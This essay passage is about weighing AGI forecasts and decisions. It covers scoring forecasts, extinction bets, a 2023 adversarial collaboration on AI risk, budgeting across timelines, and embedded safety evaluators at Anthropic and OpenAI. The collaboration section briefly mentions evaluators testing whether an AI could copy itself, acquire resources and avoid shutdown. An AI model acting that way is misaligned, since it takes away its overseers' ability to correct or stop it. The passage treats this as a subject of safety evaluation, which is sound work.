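Scores from a few questions are unreliable. If the event in question C had happened, the bold forecaster would have averaged 0.01 and the cautious one 0.11, which reverses the result. A fair comparison needs many questions about events that don't all depend on one another. Both people must also answer the same questions, or one could improve her average by choosing easy ones. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself.

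### Bets on the end of the world

Betting on a forecast gives people a financial reason not to exaggerate. But in experiments, paying people for accuracy often didn't remove their bias, so the larger benefit of a bet may be that two people have to agree on exactly what they are betting about.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so the sceptic has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

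Suppose a sceptic pays a believer $1,000 now, and she promises to repay $1,500 in five years if the world still exists. At 3% interest, $1,000 grows to $1,159 in that time. If p is her credence that the world will end first, she expects to gain when:

(1 − p) × 1,500 < 1,159

The believer expects to gain from the bet if she puts p above about 23%, and the sceptic expects to gain if he puts it below that. If she says 40% and he says 1%, both should be glad to bet.

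She could still have a good reason to refuse. The terms amount to borrowing at about 8.4% a year, and a bank loan at 6% would be cheaper and would also go unpaid if the world ended. The sceptic also has to trust her to keep enough money to repay him, although she may see little point in saving. People can avoid both problems by betting on nearer events, such as a test score or a company's revenue, but those aren't bets on extinction.

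### Working with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptical ones were superforecasters. They looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100.

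The discussions moved neither group much towards the other. Afterwards, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

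The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause severe harm, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come. A funder who knew only the figures for 2100 might have thought that the sceptics considered AI harmless.

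Few people changed their views, perhaps because they were stubborn or because each side had already considered the other's best arguments. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so the results don't show how a typical expert would respond. A collaboration can also fail by producing only questions that won't be settled until after the decision.

A funder can try a smaller version with two advisers who disagree. Each adviser writes a summary of the other's view that the other accepts as fair. Together they choose three questions that will have answers within two years, and each states how much each possible answer would change their view. If no answer would change either adviser's view, the funder knows not to wait for them to agree.

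### One budget for several timelines

A funder can often make a good decision without knowing which AGI timeline is right. Suppose she has $10 million to spend in blocks of $2 million. She can pay for quick projects, such as testing current AI systems, or slow ones, such as training researchers. She gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2029, a 40% chance from 2030 to 2036, and a 40% chance later or never.

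In an example with invented units, the first block of funding spent on quick projects does 10 units of good if AGI comes by 2029, 4 if it comes from 2030 to 2036, and 1 otherwise. The first block spent on slow projects does 0, 6 and 8 units in the same three cases. Each further block spent on the same kind of project does half as much good as the one before, because the best projects get funded first.

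The first slow block is worth 5.6 units on average, and the first quick block is worth 4. The second blocks are worth half as much, 2.8 and 2. If she always buys the most valuable block left, she spends $6 million on slow projects and $4 million on quick ones:

| Budget | AGI by 2029 | AGI from 2030 to 2036 | Later or never | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 19.4 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
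| All slow | 0 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| $4 million quick, $6 million slow | 15.0 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 |

The mixed budget does well on every timeline and changes little when her forecast does. If she raised the chance of AGI by 2029 to 50%, and lowered the others to 30% and 20%, she would move only $2 million from slow projects to quick ones. Two board members with very different timelines could therefore disagree about only a fifth of the budget.

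This result depends on each extra block doing much less good than the one before. If every block did as much good as the first, she should spend everything on slow projects, and would achieve nothing if AGI came by 2029. A funder who already favours one kind of project can adjust the invented figures until they support it, so somebody else should estimate them. Some people who expect AGI soon argue that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is often useless if it comes early. If they are right, she should raise her estimate of how much good quick projects do if AGI comes late, and spend more on them.

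Some decisions can't be divided like this. A government either allows a particular training run or forbids it. It can still compare how badly each choice would turn out on each timeline, and prefer one it can reverse. Waiting for experts to agree on a date is also a choice, and it turns out badly if AGI arrives first.

### Outside evaluators

Companies that profit from AI can't convincingly check their own claims about its safety. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". By late November Anthropic had given this kind of access to one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a more limited programme.

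Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture and itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that company.

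METR doesn't have this conflict because it takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six of them got company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

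Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't block METR's publications but can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority, METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

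METR's November report shows both the value and the limits of outside evaluation. It gave the public a less reassuring picture than Anthropic had given in August, though progress may also have sped up in between. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it said the evidence it removed could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the report rests on METR's judgement, which they still have to trust.

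OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

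OpenAI answered that no standards exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak may resent the company, but the restrictions Apollo has described support his complaint about access.

The programme does give assessors some protection. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.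 He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale would give an assessor a reason to please the company, though Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

### Who should decide

Forecasters and advisers can also disclose their interests. A forecaster could list her employer, shares and grants alongside her predicted dates, and say what she would lose if she moved those dates ten years later. Disclosure alerts listeners to look for independent evidence, but it may not make her any less biased.

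A stronger safeguard is to let people with a stake in the outcome give evidence but leave the decision to others. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, but its engineers can still testify. With AI, the people who understand the technology best often have the most to gain, so the people who decide may know too little to question them. Officials may also have a stake, because they may want their country to win an AI race or want to avoid blame. Everyone has some stake in a technology that might cure or kill them. A panel can reduce these problems if it includes people of different ages with opposing interests and publishes each member's reasons.

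An outsider can check for these signs before relying on a forecast or decision:

- The forecaster defines the event and gives probabilities for several dates, including a probability that it never happens.
- She wrote down in advance what would change her mind, by when and by how much.
- Somebody else has scored her earlier forecasts, including the failures.
- An informed opponent agrees that she has described his view fairly.
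- The plan still does some good if AGI arrives ten years earlier or later than she expects.
- Outside evaluators could publish unwelcome findings and say what the company had removed.
- Everyone involved disclosed their interests, and the people who made the decision did not stand to gain from a particular answer.
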